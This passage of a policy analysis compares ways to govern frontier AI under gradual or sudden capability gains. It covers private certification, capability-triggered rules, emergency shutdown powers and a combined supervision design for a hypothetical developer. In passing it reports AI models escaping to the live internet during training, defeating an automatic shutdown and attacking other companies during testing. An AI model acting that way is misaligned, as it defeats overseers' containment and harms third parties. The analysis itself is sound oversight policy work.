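Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies, each of which could use its own methods. A developer that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wrote the proposal while at several think tanks, and Singer and colleagues list him as now working at OpenAI.

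Shavell's model of liability shows what the public could gain or lose if certification replaced the threat of lawsuits. In the earlier example, an accident did $100 billion of harm, and a firm with $20 billion in assets and an even chance of being sued spent about $2.2 billion on care. Expected damages of about $3.2 billion brought its total cost to about $5.3 billion. If all the harm came from customers' misuse and certification removed the threat of lawsuits, the firm would accept any standard that cost less than $5.3 billion to meet. A standard near that limit would cut the chance of an accident from 32% to about 16%, but one that cost less than $2.2 billion would leave the public worse off than liability alone.

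Developers would prefer the cheapest certifier, so competition could push standards down. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers. Winter and Bullock observe that the scheme, like a similar proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, therefore still depends on a highly competent government office.

If capabilities improve gradually, rival certifiers could try different methods and improve them. If a sudden jump appears at release, a certifier could threaten to withdraw the certificate, but Northfield could leave the scheme and release N-5 anyway. The scheme's incentive is weakest while the model is still inside the developer, because protection from claims about customers' misuse would not help Northfield if its own model broke into another company during a test, before any customer had used it.

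California has enacted a framework for such bodies. S.B. 813 deals with organisations that assess AI models for safety, and A.B. 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's description does not mention protection from lawsuits.

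### Rules that wait for a test result

A law's requirements can also apply only once a model reaches a set capability level. Such "if-then" rules impose little burden while models are harmless, and legislators don't have to predict when models will become dangerous.

The licensing rule should apply from a capability score below the one at which models become dangerous, but this margin gives early warning only when gains are gradual. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 30 and the rule applies from 10. If successive models score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the rule first applies to the model that scores 16, one model before the dangerous one. If they score 1, 2, 4 and 40, the first model the rule covers is already dangerous. In that case, the rule works only if someone tests the model before the developer's staff start using it.

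Triggers can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous test result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to run the test. The law would have to require tests on a fixed schedule and have outsiders run at least some of them. Someone also has to set the trigger at the right level. Mythos satisfied Anthropic's own safety policy, but the company restricted it for other reasons.

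LawAI has discussed a trigger under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In its example, a ban on exporting certain risky models would start when an automated system could identify the models the ban covered, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per model. AI that can do this is probably quite advanced, so the rule should take effect roughly when it is needed. At that price, small companies could also afford to comply.

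The reasoning is weaker for a sudden gain in one ability, because a model might learn to design a pathogen before any system could reliably recognise that it had. LawAI also concedes that its sample text does not force the Secretary of Commerce to announce that the condition has been met. An administration that disliked the regulation could delay the announcement for years.

### Power to stop a model

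An emergency power lets officials halt a model after they find a danger. The federal FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch bills would both create one. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, then ordered state agencies to draft one in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They would also require independent testing throughout training and deployment.

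The power to order a shutdown imposes almost no burden in a gradual year, when nobody needs it. If a sudden jump in capability appears at release, the power can limit the damage as long as the model runs only on Northfield's computers, but an order can't recall copied weights or undo the first attack. If the jump happens inside the developer, the power's value depends on how fast officials learn of the danger and how fast the machines stop. When OpenAI's model reached the live internet in September, the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand. A legal order could hardly have arrived sooner. Requiring developers to maintain and test a working shutdown switch might therefore prevent more harm than the power to order its use.

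The cap on self-improvement is the only measure here that would slow a takeoff directly. To enforce it, officials would have to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, and Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence on that question secret.

### Building authority before anyone needs it

Most of these measures need officials who understand frontier models, and a government can't hire them in the week of an emergency. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats light regulation partly as an experiment that gives a government better options later, a benefit he calls "optionality". A register of models, for instance, could show how often companies ignore the rules. Officials would miss some cases, so their count would be a minimum.

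His main example is again American drug law. The Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in 1938. By the time Congress demanded proof of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA had developed much of its method for judging effectiveness from its experience with the weaker law.

Winter and Bullock go further, opposing FDA-style licensing now but urging governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing to regulate. These preparations include confidential reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security for model weights, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in a crisis. They reason that if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5% chance of improving the outcome justifies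 the expense. They apply this argument only to public money and are much more careful about harming innovation.

Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because laboratories, professions and insurers have not yet organised around them. Winter and Bullock of LawAI think regulation is harder to reverse than people expect. If Carpenter is right, a government can try a licensing requirement early and drop it if it fails, but if Winter and Bullock are right, it should prepare the requirement without yet bringing it into force.

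Time is a problem for both. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter accepts that the worst harms from AI could leave a society unable to recover and learn from them. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years. In Illinois, audits start almost 18 months after the governor's signature. The table applies that delay to the earlier example of AI that improves AI software, in which the first doubling takes six months.

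| r | Doublings in 18 months | Growth before the first audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64-fold |
| 1 | 3 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4-fold |

With r = 2, any number of doublings fits into about 20 months, so an agency that took two years to set up would open after the process had reached its physical limits. If takeoff lasted decades, Congress could wait for clear evidence of danger, pass a law and still have years to hire. Officials who already have the authority can act much faster, as the Commerce Department did against Fable.

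The licence example gives a rough value for readiness. If the probability is 90% for gradual gains and 5% for each kind of jump, a permanent licence has an expected loss of about 0.07 units per release. A licence that stays dormant until a visible jump avoids the losses on the other two paths and has an expected gain of 0.05 × 1.1, or about 0.055 units. If one unit is a billion dollars, readiness is worth up to $55 million per release, or half that if the trigger works only half the time.

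If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% instead, the permanent licence gains 0.22 and the dormant one gains 0.33 times the probability that its trigger works. The dormant licence is then better only if the trigger works more than about two-thirds of the time, even if keeping it ready takes no resources. Someone who expects jumps and doubts that the trigger would work should prefer a permanent licence.

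### How dormant powers go wrong

A government that has a power may find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock call this the problem of giving regulators a hammer, and reply that elected officials should supervise the regulators. That reply is weaker when the elected officials are the danger. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list, although such powers would be the most suitable for the worst catastrophes.

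Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A federal court has since granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The injunction shows that courts can restrain such abuse, though it doesn't settle the case.

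The same episode weakens the argument against creating new powers. Officials already had broad authority under older laws, and they used export controls against Fable even though Congress had never passed a law on frontier models. A specific statute could replace that improvised authority with a narrower one. It could require a written finding about a named danger, end each order after 30 days unless a judge extended it, and bar any other use of the power. It would also have to prevent officials from ignoring a danger they had seen. An independent testing body could declare that the trigger had been met, so that the decision would not depend on a president who might be hostile or indifferent.

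### A combined design in two different years

Each measure covers some paths better than others, so a combination might cover more.

| Measure | Gradual gains | Jump visible at release | Jump inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supervision | Tracks many small updates | Gives notice, but no veto by itself | Strong with continuous access |
| Transparency and incident reports | Cheap and informative | Public learns at about the time of release | Often late |
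| Private certification | Can adapt | Developer may leave | Weak incentive |
| Triggered rule | Dormant until needed | Works if the test covers the danger | Works only if testing comes before use |
| Emergency stop | Rarely needed | Limits further harm | Depends on speed and access |

Suppose a law places supervisors inside every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI development, including a company called Northfield. By default, Northfield sends the supervisors its test results 14 days before a release and may go ahead unless they object. But if a saved copy of a model in training shows a named dangerous capability in testing, or scores more than six months ahead of the trend, Northfield needs permission before its staff may use the model. Until then, a small team tests it on isolated computers. The authority has 30 days to decide or ask a court for more time.

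Mythos would probably have crossed a six-month threshold on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend. It would have fallen short on Anthropic's index of general ability, which put it about five months ahead, so the choice of test would matter as much as the threshold.

In a gradual year, Northfield releases two on-trend models, N-5 and N-6. It files its results while its staff are already using each model, so neither release is delayed. Suppose this light review costs 0.1 per release, including the supervisors' salaries, and catches 40% of dangerous models, compared with 80% under the full licence. It then prevents 0.19 of harm per release, for a net gain of 0.09, compared with a net loss of 0.12 under the full licence. False alarms reduce that gain, but if each one leads to an ordinary full review, the trigger could misfire on about 40% of releases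 before the gain fell to zero.

The next year, a saved copy of N-7 completes a simulated attack that N-6 couldn't finish. The supervisors confirm the result within two days, and approval is now required before internal deployment instead of before release. Northfield's staff keep working with N-6 while reviewers test N-7 and try to breach its containment. The authority might then let a few security engineers use N-7 to find software flaws, but refuse wider use until Northfield has fixed the weaknesses the reviewers found.

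In the original example, a licence for release made a net loss of 0.4 when the jump happened inside the developer, because only 10% of dangerous models reached the gate before doing harm (e was 0.1). If moving the gate raises e to 0.8, the licence prevents

5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

At the same cost of 0.5, the loss of 0.4 becomes a gain of 0.3.

This result assumes that the supervisors notice the jump in time. The gain disappears if fewer than half of dangerous models reach the review before doing harm. Some harm will also happen too early for any review at internal deployment to prevent it. OpenAI's September escape happened during training and its attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so the isolated computers have to contain models during both stages.

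The calculation also keeps the cost at 0.5, even though requiring a review before internal deployment slows research. If N-7 would double the speed of Northfield's researchers, a 30-day review sets them back 15 days. The review is still worthwhile if its total cost, including the preparation that made it possible, stays below 0.8. It also works only if Northfield obeys a refusal and no rival or thief gets around it.

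Even at the internal gate, reviewers catch only 20% of the dangerous models they see, so 4.2 of the 5 units of expected harm remain. Better tests that raised the detection rate to 50% would prevent another 1.2 units of harm there, but only 0.15 at the release gate, because most of the dangerous models have already done their harm by then.
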